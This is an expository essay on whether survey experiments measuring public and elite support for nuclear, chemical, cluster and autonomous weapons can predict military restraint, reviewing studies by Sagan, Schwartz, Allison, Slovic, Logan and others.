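# Whether Experimental Measures of Norm Strength Predict Restraint with Military AI

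## What norm strength means and how surveys measure it

A norm is a shared expectation about what behaviour is acceptable for a given kind of actor. Some of the best-known international norms concern weapons. Nearly all states have joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological arms, many have renounced landmines, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Norms on military artificial intelligence are newer and much less settled. Armies have begun to let software pick targets, governments disagree about how much of this to allow, and there is no record from decades of wars to show which limits held.

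Political scientists try to make up for the missing history with surveys. They describe an imagined crisis to a sample of the public, ask whether respondents would approve of a strike with a particular weapon, and treat the answers as a measure of how strong the norm against that weapon is. Much of this work replicates or disputes *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013), a study of American attitudes to nuclear weapons.

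Whether the answers predict restraint is a separate question. Restraint means not using a weapon, or limiting its use, when it is available and would bring some advantage. An army that leaves a weapon unused because it would be useless in the war at hand shows no restraint, so its conduct is not evidence about a norm.

### Norm, taboo and tradition

Most of the vocabulary comes from the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whose *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) treats a taboo as an especially forceful norm, with the qualities of "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness". Someone who holds a taboo never considers the act as an option. Tannenwald also defines the taboo as a belief rather than a behaviour, so a weapon's non-use does not by itself prove that a taboo exists.

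The record of states not using nuclear weapons is called the tradition of non-use. A tradition can arise without a taboo, from fear of retaliation, a shortage of bombs or luck. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) note in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* that some scholars instead use "tradition" for a rival explanation, in which states hold back because of precedent and because others do the same. Using the word only for the record is more useful for judging forecasts, because it separates what people believe from what states did. The record surprised people who lived through its beginning. Tannenwald recalls in *The Nuclear Taboo*, a 2007 book with the same title as the article, that the writer C. P. Snow in 1960 called it a "certainty" that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years.

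The nuclear norm resembles a taboo partly because it has what Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, calls a "bright line" between using a nuclear weapon and not using one, and crossing it would put everyone in a new world. The resemblance is imperfect because five states may lawfully possess the weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and prepare to use them. Tannenwald contrasts this with the Hindu taboo on eating beef, which leaves no room for such preparation.

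Autonomous weapons have no line that sharp. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Autonomous targeting is broader and includes any use of software to select and attack targets, whether or not a person approves each strike. Human control means that a person understands an attack well enough, and has enough time and authority, to approve it or stop it. All of this comes in degrees. An officer who glances at each target on a computer's list for a few seconds before approving it is formally in control, even if they understand little about the attack. The norm may also form out of public view. In a short overview of the field, Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, describe research by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss on how militaries can set standards for autonomous weapons by developing, testing and deploying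 them, without public debate or a treaty, and how those standards can contradict more basic commitments.

### How a norm could hold a leader back

People can refuse to use a weapon for two kinds of reason. Under the logic of consequences, they consider whether the strike will work, whether the enemy will retaliate and what allies will do. Under the logic of appropriateness, they consider whether this is something that people like them do at all. Tannenwald looks for the difference in records of decisions, in what the 1999 article calls "taboo talk". Sometimes officials say that the act is simply wrong. Sometimes they mention the taboo as something other people believe that will cause trouble, which means a norm can restrain a leader who does not share it.

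*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) distinguishes two moral objections to nuclear weapons. Some people reject them on principle. Others reject them because they kill civilians on a huge scale, and might drop the objection if a small, precise warhead would fall on soldiers in a desert. Most questionnaires would record the same "disapprove" from people with either objection or a mixture of both, even though these people might disagree once the technology changed.

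Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, lists three channels through which opposition to nuclear use could work: the leader's conscience, opinion at home and opinion abroad. A survey of the public cannot measure the leader's conscience because the leader is not in the sample, though surveys of officials come closer.

Such a survey is best at measuring domestic opinion, but that opinion can influence a decision only if the leader knows what the public thinks and cares about it, which the survey doesn't measure. Tannenwald calls public opinion an ambiguous case because it can enter a decision as a political risk or bring moral values into a discussion that would otherwise lack them.

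To measure opinion abroad, researchers need to ask people in other countries about a strike by a government other than their own. Foreign opinion has mattered to officials. In November 1950, during the Korean War, a State Department officer warned that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as ordinary bombing while its effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". Most experimenters have asked people only about their own government. In three experiments in the United States and one in India, Schwartz varied which country launched the attack and found no significant drop in support when the attacker was an ally or partner.

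Schwartz also calls the two sides of the main dispute norm optimists, who hold that norms against nuclear use are strong, and norm pessimists, who hold that they are weak. Optimists rely heavily on history, including the fact that the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, such as the Vietcong. Pessimists rely on experiments in which about half of respondents or more approve of a nuclear strike that works better or saves their own soldiers. The two camps are partly studying different people, so both could be right if leaders are more reluctant than voters to use nuclear weapons.

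### From opinions to a number

Norm strength has two parts: how widely people accept a norm, and how well it holds when breaking it would be advantageous. Scholars have no agreed way to measure it. *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) proposes two indicators, the extent to which states agree with a principle and the extent to which they have built it into international institutions. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe a scheme with four: acceptance in treaties and public argument, third parties' reactions to violations, compliance, and adoption into institutions. Neither list includes a citizen's approval of an imagined strike, though Simmons and Jo's *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* does count ordinary publics, alongside states, rebel groups and non-governmental organisations. The choice of measure matters because different concepts of norm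 strength have often led scholars to competing conclusions about how robust norms are, as Lesch and Zimmermann observe in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025). Survey researchers are measuring one part of norm strength, and probably not the one most specialists would choose first.

The usual tool is the survey experiment, in which respondents randomly receive different versions of a question or scenario. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 people to read about a militia that is about to fire rockets at a town. The government can strike the launch site tonight, and both versions of the story put expected civilian deaths at ten. A random half of the people read that a crewed jet will make the strike, and the other half read that an autonomous drone will. Suppose that 40% approve of the jet and 20% approve of the drone. Because the split was random, the two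 halves should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from sampling error, so the change of weapon caused the 20-point gap.

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Each strike in the invented case now has a weapon (jet or drone) and a chance of success (50% or 90%), which makes four possible strikes. Respondents see them in random pairs. They say whether they approve of each one, and then they must pick one of the two, even if they dislike both. Suppose the 1,000 people fall into these groups:

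| People | Approve of | Pick, when they must choose |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | every strike | the likelier success; the jet if the odds are equal |
| 200 | jet strikes only | the jet; the likelier success if the weapons are the same |
| 600 | no strike | the likelier success; the jet if the odds are equal |

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people, 200 approve of any strike and 600 approve of none. Only the first 200, or 20%, approve of a drone strike, whatever its chance of success. If everyone must choose between a drone with a 90% chance of success and a jet with a 50% chance, both groups choose the drone. The 600 do so because they would rather that a strike they cannot prevent at least worked. So 80% of the same people choose the drone.

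The usual summary of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in support when one feature changes and the others vary at random. The drone's AMCE on choices comes from pairing each drone strike with a strike drawn at random from the four, and treating two identical strikes as a coin toss. The 800 people who put success first pick the drone strike 37.5% of the time, and the 200 who put the jet first pick it 25% of the time, for an average of 35% across the sample. Jet strikes paired the same way are chosen 65% of the time, so the drone's AMCE is 35 minus 65, or −30 percentage points. By the same calculation, raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% has an AMCE of +45 points. On approval, the AMCE of success is zero, because nobody in the sample changes from disapproval to approval when the odds improve.

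A newspaper could truthfully report that 80% of respondents reject autonomous strikes, that 80% would choose an autonomous strike over a crewed one when it is more likely to succeed, or that autonomy lowers support for a strike by 30 points.

Real data show a similar pattern. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in January 2023 with 1,046 American adults. In the scenario, Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering a strike on a munitions factory. The experiment randomly varied four features of the strike: the target country, the weapon (nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber), the chance of success (65% or 95%), and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each participant saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike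 from 1 to 5 and chose one from each pair.

On the approval scale, respondents on average "somewhat disapprove" of nuclear strikes, yet they picked the nuclear option 32.7% of the time in the forced choice. This is less surprising because they had to choose one strike from each pair, so the average option scores 50% even among people who oppose the whole war. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a nuclear weapon on approval was −0.91 points relative to a conventional one. Even a conventional strike with few deaths and a 65% chance of success rated only about 2.8, just under the middle of the scale.

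Respondents' stated priorities differed from their ratings. About 71% said that the number of casualties was very important to their decisions, against 58% for the type of weapon. In their ratings, moving from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered a strike's score by 0.57 points, less than switching to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon did. Comparisons between features need care because an AMCE depends on the range of values the researchers chose. Raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% added only 0.18 points, but a step from 10% to 95% might have added much more.

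Ordinary polls, which ask a general question without a scenario, tend to find much more opposition to nuclear use than experiments do. Battistelli and Farruggia polled 802 Italians in January 2025, and 81% said that nuclear weapons differ fundamentally from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong. They argue that such a poll captures a detached opinion, while a scenario with a threatened city elicits a more emotional and immediate response. That seems plausible, but it leaves open which is closer to a leader's state of mind in a crisis.

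### Four things a survey could predict

Talk of surveys "predicting" restraint covers four different claims, and a measure could succeed at one while failing at the others.

The most obvious test is whether higher levels of approval go with more use. This requires approval figures for several weapons, countries or periods, and a count of how often armies used each weapon. Nuclear weapons are hard to test this way because no country has used them in war since 1945, regardless of the level of approval in polls.

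A comparison by rank ignores the absolute numbers and tests whether the most disliked weapons are used least. Forced choices and AMCEs suit this test because they order weapons even when respondents dislike all of them. However, a country may not use a weapon simply because it doesn't have it. Allison and colleagues note that the United States has no active chemical or biological weapons programme, so the absence of American nerve gas from a recent war is weak evidence about American attitudes.

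Sensitivity concerns whether the conditions that change survey answers, such as civilian deaths, the odds of success or the enemy's ability to retaliate, also change leaders' decisions. A survey could pass this test even if it got the level of approval badly wrong. Respondents might approve of strikes far more readily than any president would, yet grow more cautious for the same reasons that presidents do.

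Durability, or whether today's survey answers predict if the norm will last, is the hardest of the four to check. Tannenwald reports that 80% of Americans surveyed after the Second World War supported the atomic bombings of Japan. Within five years, American officials who were considering the bomb in Korea felt inhibited about using it. Approving of a bombing that ended a war does not imply approving of another, but a forecaster who had only the 80% figure would probably not have predicted a taboo.

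A norm's future seems to depend on how people argue about it. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found in *International Norm Disputes* that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims, but stay robust when the dispute is only over how to apply them and does not become permanent. The standard strike scenario includes no such dispute. Goddard and Larkin similarly criticize the nuclear experiments for treating the norm as a fixed constraint and leaving out the people trying to change it. The omission matters more for autonomous weapons, because governments are still arguing about what human control requires.

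## Experiments on public support for nuclear, chemical and other restricted weapons

Most experiments on public support for nuclear use reuse one of two American scenarios, an attack on a terrorist laboratory or a war with Iran. Press and colleagues wrote the laboratory scenario for their 2013 study. In it, al-Qaeda has an atomic bomb laboratory in Syria, and the United States can attack it with nuclear or conventional weapons. The researchers varied how much better the nuclear weapon would be at destroying the laboratory.

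Varying the nuclear weapon's advantage lets researchers measure how strong the norm is. If both weapons are equally likely to destroy the laboratory, people who choose the conventional one show a dislike of nuclear weapons but give up nothing by acting on it. If the conventional weapon is more likely to fail, choosing it means accepting a higher risk that the terrorists keep their laboratory, and researchers can see how much risk people accept before they switch. Press and colleagues concluded that most people would not accept much. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose steeply with their advantage, and the researchers saw only a weak aversion with few marks of a taboo. Even the opponents mostly had a practical reason, which was fear that an American strike would set a precedent and other states would later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Someone who held a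 taboo in Tannenwald's sense would reject nuclear use without considering precedents.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) wrote the harsher Iran scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* to resemble President Truman's choice in 1945 between bombing Japanese cities and invading Japan. In the scenario, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can order an invasion that will probably kill another 20,000, or bomb a major Iranian city. The bombing has three versions: a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that kills 2 million, and a conventional strike that kills 100,000.

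Sagan said that 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent the invasion (Stanford News, 2017), and he gave the same figure for the strike that kills 100,000 (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Approval was almost the same with twenty times as many deaths, which is hard to explain if respondents were weighing lives against lives. Sagan concluded that Americans' support for noncombatant immunity, the rule against deliberately killing civilians, is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) extended the work to Britain, France and Israel, and Schwartz reports that people there were largely as ready to approve of such strikes.

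Schwartz ran both stories again in 2021, changing the country that launches the strike. About 800 Americans read the laboratory story, in which a nuclear strike on an Islamic State laboratory unintentionally kills 1,000 civilians. Approval was 53.8% when the United States launched the strike, 54.3% when France did, about 44% when Pakistan did and about 40% when Russia did. Another 900 Americans read the Iran story, in which the attacker deliberately kills 100,000 civilians in a city after Iran's nuclear facilities are already gone. An American strike had 53.7% approval and an Israeli one 48.9%. Results were similar among more than 650 people in India, who supported an American strike about as much as an Indian one and a Pakistani strike significantly less.

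Schwartz set the norm optimists a test that should have been easy to pass. If the norm is strong, significantly fewer than half of respondents should approve of a strike. Approval was not significantly below half for American, French or Israeli strikes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only about 200 people read each version of the laboratory story. The margin of error on each figure is about seven points either way, so 53.8% is compatible with a true figure of 47%. Israel's strike got 4.8 points less support than America's, but with samples of this size the true drop could be anything from nothing to about 11 points. Schwartz had registered the prediction that allies would get less support before running the experiments, and then didn't find a significant drop, which counts in favour of the work's honesty.

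Americans' support for Russia's nuclear strike seems to be low because the attacker is Russia, not because Americans apply a nuclear norm to foreign governments. Schwartz tested this in a fourth experiment on more than 900 Americans, adding a version in which the attacker uses conventional weapons. Respondents supported Russia's strike less than America's with either kind of weapon.

Respondents who called the laboratory strike ethical were also far more likely to approve of it (89%) than those who called it unethical (17%). Schwartz draws on the psychological theory of virtuous violence, which holds that people often support violence because they think it is right, especially when it protects their own group. If that is correct, high approval is evidence of a competing moral rule (protect our own) rather than moral indifference. But people may also decide that they like the strike and then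 call it ethical, and Schwartz grants that the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### What lowers support

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery responded to the Iran study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). Schwartz quotes their criticism that the standard scenarios are "fairly unrealistic hard case[s]" for the norm. They also objected that respondents could choose only between a nuclear strike and a costly ground war, when a real president would have other options. According to Allison and colleagues, they argue that the norm protecting civilians shapes the nuclear taboo, and that reminding respondents of ethical or legal rules can lower support for a strike. In an article reprinted by Iran Daily, Carpenter cites the pair's replication of the Iran survey as a reason to believe that Americans would mind large-scale harm to Iranian civilians. Carpenter, Montgomery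 and Nylen later criticized such experiments in *Breaking Bad? How Survey Experiments Prime Americans for War Crimes*.

Schwartz replies that easy cases don't test a norm, because almost anyone will uphold one when breaking it brings no benefit. The norm against torture looked solid in the United States until the attacks of September 2001 gave officials a reason to break it. On the charge that the surveys steer people, Schwartz cites work by Mummolo and Peterson, who told respondents what the researchers hoped to find and saw no significant change in the results. That work addresses respondents who try to please the researcher, but not the effect of a scenario that mentions the 20,000 soldiers a strike would save and leaves out the law it would break.

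The optimists are right that the missing information matters. Koch and Wells (2021), whose scenario set the United States against a nuclear-armed rival, gave respondents vivid descriptions of what a nuclear attack would do to civilians, and support fell. Allison and colleagues report that both moral thinking and self-interest lowered support. Bowen, Goldfien and Graham (2023) used a factorial design, which varies several facts about a strike at once, much as a conjoint experiment does. Their respondents cared about environmental damage and casualties as well as military benefit, and the weight they gave to military benefit depended on the moral harm. Post and Sechser, in work that Schwartz also reviews, found that leaders' statements against nuclear use reduce support. None of these researchers found anything close to an absolute refusal to support nuclear use.

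Most of these experiments gave respondents only the case against a strike, but in a real crisis the public would hear both sides. Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025) paired arguments for and against nuclear use. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford research centre that Sagan co-directs, summarises the study. Most messages had small effects, which the counter-arguments largely cancelled. The warning that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies lowered support much more than legal and moral arguments did, and it still lowered support after respondents had read the reply.

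This is a problem for Carpenter and Montgomery, because a legal reminder that works only when nobody disputes it would soon lose its effect in a real debate about a war. The result on precedent also agrees with what opponents of the strike told Press and colleagues twelve years earlier. Fear of setting a precedent seems to be one of the more consistent findings in this literature. Whether that fear is part of a norm is debatable. It is a calculation about consequences, but it concerns how other states will behave in future, and it would weaken if one of them used a nuclear weapon first.

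### Troop deaths and the choice of bombs

The Iran story fixes the number of soldiers at risk at 20,000. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) varied that number in a survey of 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. Different groups read that continuing the ground war, which the United States was expected to win, would lead to 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American deaths. Another group read only that the war was causing political tension at home. For half of the respondents, the alternative to the ground war was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. For the other half, the strike would kill 2 million.

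When the scenario mentioned no troop deaths, about one in seven people chose the nuclear strike. With only 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth did. With 40,000 at risk, 50% chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 35.9% chose the one that would kill 2 million. Support for the two strikes was similar until the number of soldiers at risk reached 8,000, then diverged. Slovic and colleagues think some respondents were comparing ratios, because 40,000 looks like a large part of 100,000 but a small part of 2 million. Several respondents gave this reasoning in their comments.

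One group considered a strike that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. Fewer people supported it than supported a strike that would cut deaths from 8,000 to zero, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. The researchers had predicted this from prospect theory, a model of decisions under risk in which each additional life counts for less as the total grows. They call this loss of feeling at large numbers psychic numbing. It would also explain why people react so similarly to 100,000 and 2 million civilian deaths when they see only one of the figures.

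People respond differently when offered both nuclear strikes. Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues let everyone choose between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for going nuclear rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, because 169 people who had chosen the ground war now chose the smaller bomb. One of them wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain". Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%. Among those who had first seen the smaller strike, total support for going nuclear barely changed (31.6% before, 32.2% after).

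Adding a worse option didn't make the smaller bomb more popular, the way an overpriced model in a shop can help sell the one next to it. Adding a milder option did make nuclear use more popular. This matters more for forecasting restraint than the overall percentage does, since advisers decide which options a president sees. It also bears on Goddard and Larkin's point that people who object to the scale of the killing might drop the objection for a smaller warhead, though the smaller bomb in this experiment still killed 100,000 people.

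Slovic and colleagues also measured punitiveness with eight questions on subjects such as the death penalty, Hell, abortion, guns and the southern border. People who gave five or more punitive answers were almost five times as likely to support the strikes as people who gave none or one. More than 40% of the most punitive respondents would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers. Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5% against 20.6%), but the gap nearly vanished among people with equal punitiveness scores. The researchers conclude that punitiveness explains most of the party difference. That may be right, but only 13 Republicans who saw the smaller strike had a low score, and the index partly measures party because half of its questions are on issues that divide the two parties.

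### Which weapons people dislike most

A contest between a nuclear strike and a ground war can't show whether people object to nuclear weapons in particular or to any weapon with a bad name. Comparing several weapons can. The munitions-factory experiment by Allison and colleagues produced 20,920 ratings of strikes with six kinds of weapon. (These are not 20,920 separate opinions, since each respondent gave twenty, and the researchers allowed for that when they calculated their margins of error.) Holding the target, the odds of success and the number of deaths constant, the weapon changed approval on the five-point scale as follows:

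| Weapon | Change in approval relative to a conventional strike |
|---|---|
| Cyber | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Chemical | −0.73 |
| Biological | −0.76 |
| Nuclear | −0.91 |

These ratings support only some steps of the six-step hierarchy that Allison and colleagues describe as robust. The cyber advantage is too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and chemical and biological weapons are effectively tied. The large gap is between cluster munitions and the three weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons come last, by a modest but statistically clear margin.

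Weapon type could outweigh the death toll and the chance of success, which ought to matter more. The effects in the researchers' model add up to a rating of about 2.1 for a nuclear strike that kills only "some" people and has a 95% chance of success, and about 2.3 for a conventional strike that kills "a massive amount" and has a 65% chance. On average, then, respondents preferred the conventional strike even though it would kill more people and was less likely to succeed.

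That is the best evidence in these experiments for a norm that attaches to the weapon itself. Its weakness is that "some", "many" and "a massive amount" are vague, so respondents can interpret them differently for each weapon. "A massive amount" of deaths may suggest several hundred for a cluster bomb and the population of a city for a nuclear bomb. If so, part of the nuclear penalty reflects the higher death toll that respondents imagine. Allison and colleagues chose vague terms on purpose, because leaders rarely know the toll in advance and because exact figures can numb people. They also accept that weapon type stands in for other characteristics, such as how indiscriminate people believe a weapon to be.

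Raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered ratings of a conventional strike by 0.72 points, but ratings of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. The researchers suggest that respondents already assume a nuclear strike will kill many people. The scale may also have limited the drop, because a nuclear strike with few deaths was already rated about 1.8 and the lowest possible score is 1.

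Allison and colleagues report that, in the forced choice, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time when the nuclear strike had a high chance of success and the other strike a moderate one. They present this as a sharp departure from Press and colleagues, whose respondents preferred the more effective nuclear option. The 76% is hard to reconcile with the overall rate at which respondents chose nuclear strikes, 32.7%. Leaving out pairs in which both strikes were nuclear, that rate implies that respondents chose a nuclear strike over a non-nuclear one about 29% of the time on average. Better odds of success made other strikes more popular, so respondents should choose a nuclear strike with better odds than its rival more than 29% of the time, but the 76% figure means they chose it 24% of the time. The 32.7% figure is safer to use because it draws on every nuclear strike in the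 experiment.

The perceived chance of retaliation doesn't explain the ranking. The targets were in China and Russia, and the researchers asked whether China would respond to each type of strike with a significant counterattack. About 87% expected one after a conventional strike and about 88% after a chemical one. Respondents thought a counterattack slightly more likely after a biological strike than after a nuclear one, although they disliked the nuclear strike more. Fear of retaliation could still affect the ranking, because the researchers didn't ask how severe the counterattack would be, and people may well expect a nuclear strike to bring a nuclear response.

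*The lesser evil?* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023) found a different order at the bottom of the ranking. As Allison and colleagues describe the study, Americans preferred nuclear strikes to chemical ones, possibly because they associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states. Allison and colleagues did nothing to bring such states to mind, and they offered six weapons instead of concentrating on nuclear and chemical ones. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. In their own data the gap between the two weapons is small (0.18 points), so a modest change in the scenario could reverse it. Whether the public objects more to chemical or nuclear weapons is probably best treated as an open question.

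Some people who say they oppose chemical weapons don't, and Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) call them insincere norm-holders. Their study found social desirability bias, the habit of giving the answer that sounds respectable, in anonymous online surveys about chemical weapons but not in surveys about nuclear ones. This reverses the usual worry that respondents would be ashamed to admit they support a nuclear strike.

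It also means that stated disapproval of chemical weapons probably overstates people's real disapproval, which could be part of the reason if a direct survey finds less support for them than for nuclear weapons. A conjoint experiment may suffer less from this bias, because respondents who rate a chemical strike favourably can attribute their rating to its odds of success. Insincere disapproval is still relevant to restraint, because someone who feels obliged to condemn chemical weapons in a survey might also feel obliged to condemn a government that used them.

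Allison and colleagues compare their results with a recent decision only for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. More than two-thirds of their respondents strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but fewer than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions. They think this helps explain why domestic opposition to sending cluster munitions to Ukraine gained little traction. The mild aversion fits that outcome, but they also cite a 2023 poll in which a plurality of Democrats backed the Biden administration's decision and a majority of Republicans opposed it. In Slovic and colleagues' survey, by contrast, Republicans were much more willing than Democrats to use nuclear weapons. People seem to have judged the Ukraine decision by their party's view of the president, which the experiment left out.

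None of the experiments described here covered landmines or lethal autonomous weapons. Allison and colleagues mention the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and that the United States has not joined it, but mines were not among the six weapons they tested. The standard scenario would suit mines badly because it describes a single strike with a known toll, and a mine may kill someone years after the war. Allison and colleagues list lethal autonomous weapons as a subject for later work.

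### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from asking respondents different questions. Schwartz asked the same people three questions about a nuclear strike on the same Iranian city. If the president decided to launch the strike, 53.7% would approve. When asked to choose, 40.1% preferred the strike to continuing the ground war, and about a third preferred it to withdrawing all the soldiers. Schwartz added the withdrawal question in response to Carpenter and Montgomery's complaint about missing options.

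| Study | Situation | Question | Support for the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | Iran: 2 million civilians, or 20,000 US soldiers | Approve? | 60% |
| Schwartz | Terrorist laboratory: 1,000 civilians | Approve? | 53.8% |
| Schwartz | Iran: 100,000 civilians | Approve? | 53.7% |
| Schwartz | Same | Prefer to ground war? | 40.1% |
| Schwartz | Same | Prefer to withdrawal? | About 33% |
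| Slovic and colleagues | Iran: 100,000 civilians, or 40,000 US soldiers | Prefer to ground war? | 50% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Iran: 100,000 civilians, no US deaths mentioned | Prefer to ground war? | 13.8% |
| Allison and colleagues | Chinese or Russian munitions factory | Choose over a random strike? | 32.7% |

Schwartz argues that approval is the most useful of the three measures, because policymakers care less about what the public would have preferred before a strike than about whether it will support them afterwards. That is right for a president who already wants to use the weapon and is worried about a backlash. The other two measures come closer to showing whether the public would push for the strike, and they mostly show that it would not. A survey can therefore suggest that the public would do little to stop a president who wants to use the weapon, without giving any reason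 to expect that it would pressure a reluctant president to do so.

Sagan and Valentino had found no significant difference between approving of a strike and preferring it. Schwartz suggests that the norm may have strengthened somewhat between the two studies. But Schwartz also recruited respondents from an online panel in 2021 and asked about approval only after they had considered the alternatives, so the change in method could explain the different results as easily as a change in the norm. Researchers keep improving the design of these studies, which makes it very hard to compare results over time and tell whether a norm is lasting.

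Pessimists and optimists also disagree partly because they study different enemies. Pessimists mostly use enemies who can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as al-Qaeda or Iran, while optimists' evidence often comes from nuclear-armed ones. Sukin (2020) found that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after a nuclear threat from those countries. Schwartz calls such cases an easy test, which seems fair, because people who refuse to attack a country that can destroy their cities may simply be afraid of it. The public's answers might still forecast restraint very well in such a crisis, because leaders would be afraid too, but they would be weak evidence about the norm.

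Allison and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found less support than Press and colleagues did. Some of their nuclear strikes were less likely to succeed than the alternative, respondents saw a menu of weapons rather than a single conventional substitute, and the enemy could retaliate. Nobody had attacked American territory in their scenario, and such an attack might have made respondents care more about whether a strike works. Any of these differences could lower support, but because the two studies differ on all of them, comparing the results can't show how much each contributes.

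Pelopidas and Egeland (2023) would not expect the results to agree. *Thinking about What People Think about Nuclear Weapons*, their response to *Kettles of Hawks*, argues that different survey techniques reach different layers of opinion, each real in its own way, and that which layer is worth studying depends on the research question. On this view it is a mistake to ask whether the "true" American attitude is that of the 60% who approve of bombing an Iranian city or that of the large majorities who tell pollsters they want to abolish nuclear weapons. The paper also raises scholars' responsibility for how they communicate such results, an understandable worry if leaders learn from newspapers that the public would forgive a nuclear strike.

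The argument that every survey captures some real layer of opinion is persuasive, but it implies that no survey is ever wrong, and it leaves a forecaster to decide which layer will matter in a crisis. Scenario experiments try to imitate a crisis, which is a reason to trust them more than general polls. But they imitate only the first few minutes, before opponents and allies have responded.

The same people can also support both nuclear deterrence and disarmament. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Herzog 2026) reports a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries from June 2023, when Russia's nuclear threats were in the news. Respondents were scored from zero to three on support for each. They got one deterrence point each for approving of an American nuclear response to a conventional attack on an ally, approving of one to a nuclear attack on an ally, and wanting their own country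 to build nuclear weapons (or more of them). They got one disarmament point each for strongly believing that nuclear use can never be morally justified, wanting the United States to cut its arsenal, and wanting their country to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

In every country, most people scored at least one point on both scales, and the most common result was what Herzog classes as moderate support for both. Ignorance doesn't explain this pattern, because it also held among veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who work in policy.

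Some of these overlapping views are compatible. A person who would retaliate after a nuclear attack on an ally and would also like the United States to have fewer warheads counts as holding competing views, but many defence officials have thought the same. Other combinations are harder to explain, such as believing that nuclear use is never justified and approving of it in response to a conventional attack. Herzog suggests that people may want disarmament in the long run and deterrence until then, or deterrence for themselves and disarmament for everyone else, but the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

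Herzog also thinks that such mixed views leave politicians room to build support for either policy. Support for disarmament was high in Finland and Sweden, but after Russia's nuclear threats their leaders persuaded the public to back joining NATO, a nuclear alliance. Joining an alliance is very different from firing a weapon, but a forecast based on the disarmament polls would have been wrong about the decision to join.

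## Experiments with officials, legislators and wargame players

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, usually after hearing from officers and advisers, and the group involved is about as small in other nuclear-armed states. Political scientists use the term "elites" for people who make or advise on policy, such as legislators, officials and military officers. Although voters don't decide whether to use nuclear weapons, surveys of the public could still forecast what elites will do, either because elites think much as the public does or because they go along with what the public wants. Norm optimists, as Schwartz describes them, expect little support for nuclear use among both elites and the public. Surveys of the public have mostly found more support than they expected, so their case depends heavily on elites.

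### How elites differ from the public

Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran matching experiments on two samples of the American public and one of US military officers and strategists. One public sample dates from before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the other two samples date from after it began. The public was willing to support nuclear use, but the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant.

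Logan attributes the gap to differences in knowledge and salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone. Both are low for most people on nuclear weapons, so they form an opinion from the details in the scenario, such as 20,000 soldiers about to die. An officer who has studied the subject for years already has an opinion when the survey starts. Consistent with this explanation, members of the public who know or care a lot about nuclear weapons answer more like officers, in that they are less likely than other respondents to support nuclear use.

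This is good evidence, but Logan could not randomly assign knowledge, and people who follow nuclear policy probably differ from everyone else in education, age and politics. The political scientist Anton Peez summarises a rival view that gaps between elites and the public exist but come largely from such "mundane" differences. Koch and Wells's experiment, which did assign information at random, gives Logan some support. But that information covered only the harm to civilians, and strategists also know which jobs a nuclear warhead does better than a conventional one.

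These explanations lead to different predictions about the president, whose opinion counts most. Presidents are usually older, richer and better educated than the average voter, so if demographics explain the gap between officers and the public, a president should answer like an officer. If officers are reluctant because they know the subject, a new president who has spent a career on domestic policy could react to a crisis much as the public reacts to a scenario, at least until he or she has absorbed the briefings. In that case, a sample of officers and strategists would make the United States look more restrained than it is.

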